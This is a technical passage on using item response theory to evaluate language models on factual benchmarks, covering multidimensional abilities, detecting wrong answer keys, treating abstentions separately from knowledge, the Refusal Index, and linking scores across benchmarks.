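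Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, found larger differences within medicine. They tested 71 language models on 1,100 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of eleven topics, and estimated a separate ability for each topic. GPT-5 had the highest ability in eight topics, but Kimi K2, which ranked much lower overall, had a higher ability in communication skills (2.04 against 1.05). That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 31 questions were left in that topic after the researchers removed those that didn't fit, and because it is one of the most extreme among hundreds of possible comparisons.

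### Models with improbable answers

Luo and colleagues also looked for individual models whose answers fit the IRT model badly. They used a person-fit statistic, which compares the log-likelihood of a model's answers with the value expected at its ability:

Zh = (log-likelihood - expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation

Model C, scored by hand earlier, for example, got three of its five questions right, including both easy ones, and its Zh of about 0.2 is unremarkable. If C had instead missed an easy question and answered the hardest one correctly, its estimated ability would be the same, but those answers would be one-twentieth as probable and its Zh would be -2.6. Five questions are too few for Zh to be trustworthy, but the calculation is the same for longer tests.

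Luo and colleagues flagged a model's results in a topic when Zh was below -1.96. They found such results at every level of ability, but most often among weak models. Many of the flagged weak models had correctly answered at least three questions that fewer than 20 percent of all models got right. The researchers attribute these successes to sensitivity to question format.

Guessing is a simpler explanation. A weak model that picks options at random will get some hard multiple-choice questions right, and a 2PL gives those successes a probability near zero because it has no floor for guessing. The statistic would be more informative for open questions about obscure facts, where a guess almost never succeeds. A weak model with many improbable successes on those questions may have seen them during training.

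### Why one ability still predicts well

Truong and colleagues found more support for using a single ability. They fitted the Rasch model across all 22 of their datasets, with one ability per language model, and it predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.83. Giving each language model a separate ability for every dataset raised the AUC only to 0.87, even though the datasets covered very different skills.

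The gain may be even smaller for knowledge tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared shared with separate abilities for pairs of benchmarks, using results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.002 when both benchmarks tested knowledge, and by 0.011 when one tested knowledge and the other reasoning. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of whether they avoid refusing harmless ones. Models that do well on one of these tend to do badly on the other.

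These results are compatible with the evidence for several abilities, partly because AUC depends heavily on question difficulty and so is a poor way to detect them. Suppose a model has an overall ability of 0 but is half a logit better at medicine and half a logit worse at geography. On questions of difficulty 0, it gets 38 percent of the medical ones and 62 percent of the geographical ones wrong, while a fit with a single ability predicts 50 percent for both. The fit still ranks the questions within each subject correctly, so the AUC barely drops, but it overestimates the hallucination rate on these medical questions by 12 percentage points.

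Whether a single ability number is enough also depends on how much the models in the panel differ in general ability. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 2 logits across the panel, and each model's strengths and weaknesses in particular subjects have a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between ability in medicine and ability in geography is then 0.94, and a single number looks sufficient. If the models are all of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in general ability, the correlation falls to 0.50. A single number is therefore good enough for comparing a small open model with a leading commercial one, but it can easily rank two leading models in the wrong order on medicine.

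The effect of how a benchmark collects and grades answers can also look like a separate ability. Desai and colleagues found that, across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Their analysis did not include knowledge tests, but the result is a reason not to assume that multiple-choice and open questions about facts measure the same ability.

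### Multidimensional models

Multidimensional IRT gives each language model several abilities. With two, the formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a1 × theta1 + a2 × theta2 - k)))

where theta1 and theta2 are the model's abilities, a1 and a2 are the question's discriminations on each of them, and a larger k makes the question harder.

Suppose model D has an ability of 2 in medicine and 0 in geography, and model E has the reverse. On a purely medical question, with a1 = 1, a2 = 0 and k = 1, D has a 73 percent chance of success and E has 27 percent. On an equivalent geography question, the chances are reversed. A question about where a disease is common might depend on both abilities, with a1 and a2 at 0.5, giving both models a 50 percent chance. A fit with one ability would rate D and E as equal and mispredict both models' performance in both subjects.

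The extra abilities add many parameters to estimate. A 2PL for 100 models and 5,000 questions has 10,100, and a version with three abilities has 20,300. The axes are also arbitrary. An analyst could replace medicine and geography with their sum and their difference, adjust the discriminations to match, and get exactly the same predictions. To give the abilities a meaning, the analyst has to decide in advance which questions depend on which ability.

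Luo and colleagues tried to fit a multidimensional model to their 71 language models and 1,100 questions, but the estimates were unstable, so they fitted a separate 2PL to each topic. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate knowledge and reasoning abilities for only three models. With so few models, the answers can't show whether the two abilities are really separate, so the distinction depends on how the researchers sorted their questions.

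A simpler compromise is to estimate a general ability first and then let each model deviate from it by subject, with a prior that pulls the deviations towards zero. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) did this for 114 models. Reward models, which developers train to score other models' responses, were consistently better at judging responses than at answering mathematics and science questions. This seems the best option for factual benchmarks because a model with few answers in a subject gets an estimate close to its general ability instead of an erratic one.

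### Questions that stronger models miss

A second ability doesn't explain every question with negative discrimination. There are several other causes, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | Example | What a tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconception | A myth that many websites repeat | Keep the question |
| Ambiguity | "Each hour after that is twice the cost", which could mean twice the first hour or twice the hour before | Reword or remove it |
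| Outdated key | The "second most common" cause of something, which changes from year to year | Give a date and update the key |
| Wrong key | Two people eat 4 apples a day each for 30 days, and the key has 150 instead of 240 | Correct the key |
| Grading error | The grader accepts $7 but rejects $7.00 | Fix the grader and score again |

TruthfulQA, released by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, is the best-known collection of misconception questions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, probably because those models had learned popular falsehoods more thoroughly. In 2023, however, OpenAI reported that training on human feedback had greatly improved GPT-4's score. A question's discrimination can therefore change from negative to positive between generations of models, so testers shouldn't treat it as permanent.

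An outdated key marks newer models wrong for giving the current answer and older models right for giving the old one they learned. Wrong keys can also spread from one benchmark to another. Land and Bikel traced one such error to a calculus problem about prey falling from a hawk, for which the correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a multiple-choice question with 198.7 as the official answer, and JudgeBench, a later benchmark, copied the mistake.

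Grading errors can outnumber all other benchmark errors. *Fantastic Bugs* examined the first 100 GSM8K questions on a public leaderboard and judged about 30 of them invalid. In 93 percent of those cases, the fault was in the automatic grader. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised.

It is hard to tell these causes apart using only the models' answers. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts both wrong keys and questions that test an unintended skill as defects, and notes that either one typically makes a question less consistent with the rest of the test. *Fantastic Bugs* used such inconsistencies only to decide which questions people should check. It ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions, and experts reviewed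 the 50 most suspicious in each. Up to 84 percent of those 50 were flawed. The paper recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes.

### Finding wrong keys with a ceiling

Land and Bikel developed a more elaborate method based on the ceiling in the 4PL, which is the chance that even an extremely able model matches the key. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Four ask which of several responses is best, and three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. They chose the models so that no two had nearly the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

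They first removed 1,822 uninformative questions, mainly ones to which every model except the reward models had given the same answer. Then they estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 questions on which success correlated at least weakly with success on the rest of the test. This kept most of the wrong answer keys from distorting the ability scale.

With the abilities fixed, they fitted a separate 4PL curve to each of the 19,164 remaining questions. A low ceiling should mean that a question's key is suspect, but most of the estimated ceilings were almost exactly 1 and others almost exactly 0, so the questions were hard to rank. The program could also converge on a poor solution. For one question with a wrong key, it estimated a harmless-looking ceiling of 0.73.

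Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice more, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. The curve can only rise with ability or stay flat when the ceiling is 1, but it falls when the ceiling is 0, meaning that stronger models match the key less often. They score each question by taking the average log-likelihood per model with a ceiling of 0 and subtracting the average with a ceiling of 1. A positive score means the falling curve fits better.

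Suppose 10 of 20 weak models match the key, but only 2 of 20 strong models do. A rising curve fits these answers best when it stays flat at 30 percent, which gives an average log-likelihood of -0.61. A falling curve can go from 50 percent for the weak models to 10 percent for the strong ones, which gives -0.51. The score is the difference, 0.10. Over 40 models, this difference makes the answers almost 60 times as probable under the falling curve.

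In the real data, 874 questions had a positive score. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read arguments for and against each key and decide whether it was right, wrong or a matter of taste. Excluding matters of taste, 95 percent of the 200 questions with the highest scores had a wrong key. Of all 874, 81 percent had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3 percent of the questions without a positive score.

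The method depends on having enough models. Among the 100 highest-scoring questions, the share with wrong keys was 98 percent with the full panel, 97 percent with 57 models, 90 percent with 29 and 71 percent with 7. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten most able models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well, and 91.5 percent of its top 200 questions had wrong keys. A benchmark maker who doesn't want to fit a 4PL can get most of the benefit by reading the questions that the best models miss.

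The 95 percent figure is probably somewhat too high, because GPT-5.4 may make the same factual errors as the other strong models. Removing it from the panel barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out errors that all of them share. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-scoring questions by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted an answer key that was a matter of taste.

A question can have a positive score even when its answer key is correct. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers independent experts have checked, yet six of its 165 questions had a positive score. Weak models answered these six almost at random, while strong models tended to choose the same plausible option, which the key marks as wrong. If the experts are right, the strong models share an error. A wrong key could produce the same pattern of answers, so Land and Bikel recommend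 using the score only to choose questions for review.

Questions that every model misses need the same care. Land and Bikel inspected 27 of them and found that 22 had wrong answer keys and 5 were matters of taste. Most of these questions asked which of two responses was better. On a test of obscure facts, though, every model may miss a question simply because the fact is too obscure.

### What wrong keys do to a hallucination rate

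A wrong answer key makes a model's correct answer count as a hallucination. Suppose a very reliable model takes an open-ended test and, of every 100 questions, gets 90 right, gets 2 wrong and abstains on 8. Suppose also that 5 percent of the keys are wrong, spread evenly over the questions, and that the model's mistakes never match a wrong key. The wrong keys then make 4.5 of its 90 right answers look like errors.

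| Error rate | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong over all questions | 2/100 = 2% | 6.5/100 = 6.5% |
| Wrong over attempted questions | 2/92 = 2.2% | 6.5/92 = 7.1% |
| Wrong over questions not answered correctly | 2/10 = 20% | 6.5/14.5 = 45% |

Errors in the answer key distort the measured error rates of the best models most. If 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong, a model that always answers and is wrong half the time would have a measured error rate of 52.5 percent, which is close to its true rate. But two models with true error rates of 2 and 4 percent would have measured rates of 6.9 and 8.8 percent, so a model that makes half as many mistakes would look only slightly better. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent hallucinations will come from the answer key.

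Wrong keys distort ability estimates too. On questions of difficulty 0, a model with an ability of 4 should answer 98 percent correctly. With 5 percent of the keys wrong, it scores 93 percent, and a Rasch fit that takes the difficulties as known would estimate its ability at about 2.6. The estimate for a model with an ability of 0 would fall by only 0.1, so the measured gap between the two models would shrink from 4 logits to 2.7.

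Deleting every question that strong models miss would remove the errors they share as well as the wrong keys. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 30 have wrong keys and 20 concern a false belief that all strong models hold. A strong model answers the 30 correctly but is marked wrong, gives the false answer to the 20, and misses 40 of the other 950, so its measured error rate is 9 percent. Removing only the wrong keys gives the correct figure of 6.2 percent, while deleting all 50 questions gives 4.2 percent. Deleting all 50 would make the model look more reliable than it is, and a later model that had unlearned the false belief would not score higher for it.

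Automatic screening carries this risk even when it is meant to improve the fit. Luo and colleagues dropped 455 of their 1,100 medical questions because they correlated too weakly, or negatively, with the rest of their topic. Their IRT model's accuracy in predicting held-out answers then rose from 81.2 to 83.3 percent, but part of that gain probably came from no longer testing the model on the dropped questions.

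Shared errors are among the most important things for a test of factual reliability to measure, because comparing one model's answer with another's won't reveal an error that both make. Benchmark makers should check each suspicious question against a primary source, correct the key if it is wrong, and keep the question if the key is right. If IRT fits a question they keep badly, they can leave it out of the ability estimate and still count it in the error rate.

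## Telling ignorance from willingness to guess

Suppose two models take the same 100 questions and each answers 40 correctly. The first guesses on the remaining 60 and gets them all wrong, while the second abstains on 45 and gets 15 wrong. If a tester records only whether the model answered each question correctly, a Rasch fit gives both models the same ability, even though the first hallucinates on 60 percent of the questions and the second on 15 percent.

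Predicting a hallucination rate therefore takes a second number besides ability, for the model's willingness to answer.

Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, appear to differ more in their willingness to guess than in what they know. Their hallucination rates on *KGHaluBench* were 30 and 59 percent, respectively. They described the right subject equally often, and each then got about 52 percent of the requested facts wrong, but Llama abstained on 31 percent of the questions and Gemma on only 3 percent.

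### Three ways to code an abstention

A tester who wants to fit an ordinary IRT model has to decide what to enter in the response matrix when a model abstains. The usual options are to count the abstention as wrong, to leave the cell empty, or to give partial credit. If all 100 questions in the opening example have a difficulty of 0, the choice gives these Rasch abilities:

| Coding of an abstention | Guessing model | Cautious model |
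|---|---|---|
| Wrong | -0.41 | -0.41 |
| Missing | -0.41 | 0.98 |
| One third of a correct answer | -0.41 | 0.20 |

To find out how much the cautious model knows, the tester could make it answer the 45 questions it skipped. If it got 9 of them right, its total would be 49, which corresponds to an ability of -0.04. None of the three codings gives that figure.

Counting abstentions as wrong underestimates a cautious model's knowledge. This may be acceptable if the tester only cares how often users get a right answer. But if the developer changes the instructions so that the model abstains more, its estimated ability will fall even though its knowledge is the same.

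Treating abstentions as missing inflates a model's estimated ability, because models tend to skip questions they are unlikely to get right. A model that knew exactly which answers it lacked would get every attempted question right, and its estimated ability would be infinite even if it knew very little. The likelihood needs only the filled cells, so the method does work when the reason for a gap is unrelated to the answer the model would have given, as when a benchmark adds questions after testing an older model.

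This coding also distorts the estimated difficulty of questions. Suppose 100 models of ability 0 are asked about an obscure fact. Ten answer correctly, 30 guess wrongly, and 60 abstain because they have not learned the fact. If all 100 had answered, about 10 percent would have been right, which implies a difficulty of 2.2. Of the 40 that answered, 25 percent were right, so the estimated difficulty is only 1.1. The error is largest for questions with the most abstentions, which are often about rare facts.

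For multiple-choice exams, Frederic Lord proposed in 1974 that a skipped question should earn the average credit for a random guess, such as a quarter of a point when there are four options. People who skip then score the same, on average, as people who guess blindly. However, a random guess is almost never right on most open questions, so for them Lord's rule gives nearly the same result as counting the abstention as wrong.

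A larger credit for abstaining rewards caution, which may be a good idea, but the score no longer measures knowledge. *KGHaluBench* gives an abstention one point out of three. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B earned 18.4 and 18.8 percent of the possible points from correct facts, but their published accuracies, which include this credit, are 29 and 20 percent. GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 mini, with 49.6 percent against 48.1, but about 17 of its percentage points came from abstentions, while GPT-4.1 mini hardly ever abstained.

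With an IRT model for ordered outcomes, we don't have to choose how much credit to give an abstention. The model places wrong answers, abstentions and right answers in that order on a single ability scale and estimates the distances between them. But it still assumes that two equally able language models are equally likely to abstain, which is false for Llama and Gemma.

### A two-step tree

Psychometricians have developed models that treat the tendency to skip questions as a separate trait. Rebecca Holman and Cees Glas proposed one in 2005, and in 2012 Paul De Boeck and Ivailo Partchev described a broader family that represents each response as the result of a tree of decisions. For factual questions, the tree needs two steps. The first is whether the language model attempts the question or abstains, and the second is whether an attempted answer is right or wrong.

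Let theta be the model's knowledge and phi its willingness to answer. Each question has a difficulty, b, and an attempt threshold, g, which is the willingness at which a model attempts it half the time. In the simplest version,

P(attempt) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(phi - g)))

P(correct given attempt) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(theta - b)))

P(hallucination) = P(attempt) × (1 - P(correct given attempt))

Suppose two models both have a knowledge of 0, but one has a willingness of 3 and the other has a willingness of 0. Each gets an easy question, where b and g are both -1, and a hard one, where b and g are both 2.

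| | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing model, easy question | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Willing model, hard question | 9% | 64% | 27% |
| Cautious model, easy question | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| Cautious model, hard question | 1% | 10% | 88% |

The willing model's hallucination rate more than doubles on the hard question, while the cautious model's rate halves because it rarely attempts that question. Harder questions don't always produce more hallucinations. If a model becomes more cautious as questions get harder, its hallucination rate over all questions, including those it declines, can be highest at medium difficulty, where it still attempts questions but often gets them wrong.

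To fit the tree, an analyst changes what each cell contributes to the likelihood. An abstention contributes 1 - P(attempt), a right answer contributes P(attempt) × P(correct given attempt), and a wrong answer contributes P(hallucination). If the analyst fits the two steps separately, the second step uses only the attempted questions and treats abstentions as missing data. If the analyst fits both steps together, with a correlation between knowledge and willingness, a model's abstentions also inform the estimate of its knowledge.

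Even the joint fit assumes that, for a model with given traits, whether it attempts a question is unrelated to whether its answer would be right. This is doubtful if the model can detect which facts it has learned. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) relates abstention to a model's confidence while controlling for question difficulty, and treats confidence as a separate cause of abstention. A model may therefore answer one of two equally hard questions and skip the other because it has learned the answer only to the first.

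The hallucination formula still holds in that case, because every wrong answer requires an attempt and an error. But theta now measures accuracy only on the questions the model chooses to answer. The cautious model in the opening example is right on 40 of its 55 attempts, or 73 percent, but would be right on only 49 percent of all questions if it had to answer every one. An analyst who treats 73 percent as a measure of the model's knowledge will overestimate how well it would do if told to guess.

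### Obscure subjects and invented ones

The attempt threshold must be separate from difficulty because a model may have equally little knowledge of two subjects but guess far more often about one of them. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HALLUHARD* with 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure subjects, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same question templates but named artworks and papers the researchers had invented.

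Models tended to guess about the obscure works and to abstain on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works have left enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess, whereas invented works have left none. In the two-step tree, the invented works would have a higher attempt threshold. Questions about them have no correct answer, so the probability of a hallucination equals the probability of an attempt.

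A test that uses only invented subjects could make some models look cautious even though they guess freely about obscure real ones. Not every model is cautious about invented subjects, though. Llama 4 Scout made up facts about most of Giordano and Razniewski's invented entities.

### The nominal response model

R. Darrell Bock's nominal response model, published in 1972, treats the outcomes as competing with one another instead of arranging them in steps. Bock developed it for the options of multiple-choice questions. Each outcome k has a slope, s, and an intercept, t, and its probability is

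P(outcome k) = exp(s_k × theta + t_k) / sum of the same expression over all outcomes

The outcomes need no fixed order, so abstention can be typical of weak models on one question and of middling models on another. But with theta as the only trait, equally able models still have the same chance of abstaining. Adding willingness solves this. In a simple version for factual questions, the three outcomes have the weights

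right: exp(theta - b)

abstain: exp(g - phi)

wrong: 1

and each probability is the outcome's weight divided by the sum of all three. Here g is the willingness at which an abstention and a wrong answer are equally likely.

The nominal model and the tree differ in how they treat a gain in knowledge. Suppose a language model is equally likely to be right, be wrong or abstain on a question, and its knowledge then rises by 2 logits while its willingness stays the same. Under the nominal model, the chances become 79 percent right, 11 percent wrong and 11 percent abstaining. Under the tree, they become 59 percent right, 8 percent wrong and 33 percent abstaining. Abstention stays at 33 percent in the tree because the chance of an attempt doesn't depend on knowledge.

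The nominal version seems more natural for facts recalled from memory, since a model that has learned an answer should be less likely to abstain. An analyst could also let knowledge affect the first step of the tree. Comparing how well the two versions predict held-out outcomes would be a better way to choose between them than intuition.

### Refusals and propensities in language models

No published IRT model of factual hallucination seems to keep abstention as a separate outcome. The closest example concerns politics. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 prompts on economic and social issues and collected responses from ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model, and versions of each that they had trained towards liberal or conservative views. They first fitted a 2PL to whether a language model declined to take a position. For responses that did take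 one, they fitted an ordinal model to how strongly the response agreed or disagreed.

Wachter and colleagues found that the unmodified models often avoided political questions rather than showing a clear bias. A test that forces an answer would miss this avoidance. Applying the same two-stage structure to factual questions would require a second stage that models whether an answer is right or wrong. It would also require many more language models, because the study's 630 responses to each prompt were repeated runs of only six. Wachter and colleagues interpret the trait in both stages as ideological bias, whereas a study of hallucination would need to separate willingness to answer from knowledge.

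Another line of work measures a model's propensities (what it tends to do) separately from its capabilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, include ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, among their four propensities. More of a capability always helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. They therefore multiply two logistic curves:

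P(success) = A × 1/(1 + exp(-a × (phi - l))) × 1/(1 + exp(-a × (u - phi)))

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a is the steepness, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Too much caution leads to failure on questions that the supplied text answers, as does too much willingness to guess on questions that it doesn't. When a task has no upper limit, the formula reduces to the 2PL.

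Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, helped on benchmarks such as TimeQA and MentalQA, where half the questions can't be answered from the supplied passage. This supports measuring willingness to guess as a separate trait, although answering from a passage is a different skill from recalling a fact.

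The limits l and u are rough because a language model assigns them by reading the task. In the larger battery, which covers 28 propensities, both assigned limits matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5 percent of items, and both were within one level of the intended ones, on a seven-level scale, for 83 percent.

### The Refusal Index

A low willingness to guess prevents hallucinations efficiently only if the model skips questions it would otherwise get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of abstaining on a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to miss, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to its errors.

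A single run doesn't reveal these chances, so the researchers test each model twice. The first run allows abstentions, and the second makes the model answer the questions it skipped. For the cautious model in the opening example, the two runs might give these counts:

| | Right when it has to answer | Wrong when it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first run | 40 | 15 |
| Abstained in the first run | 9 | 36 |

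The method assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly it prompts the model to abstain and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong, and that these scores, once rescaled, have a joint normal distribution. It then finds the correlation that best reproduces the four counts. The Refusal Index here is about 0.72. If the model had skipped 45 questions at random, the index would be close to 0.

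Pan and colleagues checked the Refusal Index on SimpleQA against a method that takes more computation. They asked each question 100 times, used the share of abstentions to measure the model's uncertainty, and calculated an AUC for how well this predicted errors. Across models, the AUC had a correlation of 0.85 with the Refusal Index.

Their test of the normal assumption is less convincing. They compared how well four families of distribution fitted the tables of counts, and the normal family fitted best on average. But once the totals are fixed, such a table has only one free number, so any family with one adjustable parameter can match it exactly if its range is wide enough. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the family is correct.

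Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index across 16 models, and a model's developer was a better predictor. Most Claude and Qwen models had a higher index than expected from their accuracy, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models had a lower one. Knowledge, willingness and the ability to recognise one's own ignorance therefore seem to be partly separate.

The Refusal Index ranked models less consistently than accuracy (the share of correct answers) did. Across eight combinations of prompts and benchmarks, Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.47 for the index, 0.87 for accuracy and 0.25 for random rankings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is fairly weak and needs large datasets. A small difference in the index between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

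### How easily willingness changes

Pan and colleagues also showed how much instructions matter. They used four prompts, ranging from an instruction to answer when confident to an instruction to be very cautious. The more cautious prompts had a larger share of worked examples in which the response was an abstention. For five models on SimpleQA, the standard deviation of the abstention rate across prompts was 39 percent of its mean. The equivalent figure was 31 percent for the share of correct answers and only 9 percent for the Refusal Index, although the index varied by 23 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

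The models' stored knowledge was the same under all four prompts, so the change in correct answers mostly reflects willingness to guess. A tester who counted abstentions as wrong would have estimated four different abilities for the same model.

The amount of reasoning can have an even larger effect. *Jais 3* (2026) introduces six open models specialised in Arabic, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. With high-effort reasoning, they abstained on 80 to 94 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions they didn't answer correctly, compared with a median of 4 percent for other open models. With low-effort reasoning, every Jais 3 model abstained on less than 3 percent of such questions, and the models' F-scores rose because they answered far more questions.

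A model that abstains often can still be wrong on most of the questions it answers. The scores of the largest Jais 3 model with high-effort reasoning imply roughly 3 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 91 abstentions per 100 questions, so about two thirds of the answers it gave were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and almost never abstained. Jais 3 gave far fewer wrong answers in total, but an answer from GPT-5.6 Sol was much more likely to be right.

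Reasoning can make a model more or less willing to guess. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

Willingness to guess also varies between benchmarks. In the same set of results, Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on none of the SimpleQA Verified questions it failed to answer correctly, but on 54 percent of such questions in AA-Omniscience. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the figures were 3 and 83 percent. Some of this may come from differences in the instructions or grading, but an estimate of willingness from one benchmark would have badly mispredicted the hallucination rate on the other.

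A model's willingness to guess depends partly on what its developers reward. *Jais 3* repeats OpenAI's argument that benchmarks which count only correct answers encourage guessing, because a guess can earn credit that an abstention can't. The incentive depends on the scoring rule. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns 0, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k).

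| Scoring rule | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 50% |
| Wrong answers cost 3 points | 75% |
| Abstentions earn a third of a point, wrong answers cost nothing | 33% |
| F-score | half the model's current F-score |

The chance of being right above which a guess raises the F-score depends on the model's current score. It is 10 percent for a model with an F-score of 20 percent and 40 percent for a model with an F-score of 80 percent. The F-score therefore rewards weaker models for guessing at lower odds, which is a strange incentive for a measure of reliability.

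Testers can state the scoring rule in the prompt and see whether a model follows it. *I-CALM* (2026) studies prompts that spell out the payoffs for answering and abstaining, without changing the model. A useful check would be the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain, which *Causal Evidence* estimates with a logistic regression. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, this confidence should be near 75 percent, provided that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

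A tester can run each model once with a fixed instruction that allows abstentions, then ask it to answer the questions it skipped. The forced answers complete the response matrix, so the tester can estimate knowledge with a standard Rasch or 2PL fit without deciding how to score abstentions. The first run measures the model's willingness to guess and its hallucination rate under that instruction. If the instruction changes, the tester needs to repeat only the first run.

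## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Even if both response matrices are complete, the ability of a model tested on SimpleQA cannot be compared with that of a model tested on AA-Omniscience unless the matrices share some items or models. Each separate fit has its own arbitrary zero and, in a 2PL, its own unit. Linking uses the shared items or models to place the separately calibrated tests on one scale.

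### Shared items

Suppose two benchmarks have three questions in common, and a tester fits the Rasch model to each benchmark separately.

| Shared question | Difficulty on the first scale | Difficulty on the second scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | -1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | -0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The questions are identical, so the difference must come from the two scales having different zero points. Adding 0.8 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale converts them to the first scale. For example, a model with an ability of 0.5 on the second scale has an ability of 1.3 on the first.

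Now suppose the third question had leaked onto the web before developers trained the models that took the second benchmark. More of those models get it right, so its estimated difficulty on the second scale falls from 0.7 to -0.5. The differences are now 0.8, 0.8 and 2.0, which average 1.2, so every model that took only the second benchmark looks 0.4 logits better than it is. On a set of questions where such a model's true error rate is 50 percent, the tester would predict 40 percent.

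A 2PL needs a conversion for the unit as well as the zero. The mean-sigma method takes both from the shared questions:

theta on first scale = A × theta on second scale + B

A = standard deviation of difficulties on first scale / standard deviation on second

B = mean difficulty on first scale - A × mean difficulty on second

The leak raises A from 1 to 1.85 and B from 0.8 to 2.08. A model with an ability of 1 on the second scale then converts to 3.9 instead of the correct 1.8.

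Using more shared questions reduces the error from a single leak. When the tester averages the differences, the error equals the fraction of shared questions that leaked times their average drop in difficulty. In this example, one leaked question in thirty would cause an error of only 0.04 logits, but if a third of the questions leaked, the error would be 0.4 logits however many there were. The median difference is safer because it stays close to the right value as long as well under half of the questions have leaked. In the example, it is still 0.8.

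A tester can also look for outliers and drop them, but three questions are too few for this. If two of them had leaked, the results would look much as if the third had become harder.

### Shared models

Benchmarks rarely share questions, because each maker usually writes new ones. The main exception is revised editions, such as SimpleQA Verified, which takes its questions from SimpleQA. But a question whose answer key Google corrected is no longer the same item and shouldn't be used to link the two benchmarks' scales.

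Benchmarks have models in common because developers and testing firms run each new model on many tests. The shift between two scales is the difference in these models' average ability, just as with the average difficulty of shared questions. If the shared models have an average ability of 0.5 on one scale and -0.3 on the other, the shift is 0.8.

Using models tested on two benchmarks to put both on one scale requires assuming that each model has the same ability on both. A language model doesn't tire or learn between tests as a person might, because its weights stay fixed. But its ability could still differ if the benchmarks cover different subjects, or if one tester allowed it to search the web.

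Shared models also can't distinguish a benchmark with hard questions from one on a subject that all models are bad at. If every model has learned less about law than medicine, the law questions get higher difficulties. These difficulties still work for predicting the error rates of similar models, but not for a model with unusual strengths. If a model trained on medical journals were tested only on the medical benchmark, its ability on the common scale would be high, and the tester would underestimate its error rate on law.

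The assumption is safest when both tests come from the same benchmark. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divided benchmarks into subsets of at least 100 questions, because fitting a 3PL to all the questions at once would have taken too much computation. It calibrated each subset separately and joined the scales with the mean-sigma method. Every model had answered every question, so all the models could be used to link the scales.

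We can roughly link two factual benchmarks using published scores. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4 percent of questions correctly on the FACTS memory test and 56 percent on the first version of AA-Omniscience, or 1.17 and 0.24 in logits. If we treat each benchmark as a single Rasch question, AA-Omniscience is 0.93 logits harder. GPT-5 scored 55.8 percent on the FACTS test, or 0.23 logits, so we would expect it to score -0.70 logits, or 33 percent, on AA-Omniscience.

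This prediction is very uncertain. Suppose the gap between a model's abilities on the two benchmarks varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Gemini 3 Pro's difference from the average gap then adds error to the estimated shift, and GPT-5's difference adds error to its own predicted score, so the 95 percent range for GPT-5 runs from 11 to 67 percent. Using twenty shared models instead of one would reduce the error in the shift from 0.5 to 0.11 logits, but GPT-5's range would still be 15 to 58 percent. With many shared models, we can estimate accurately how much harder one benchmark is than the other and still predict a particular model's score poorly.

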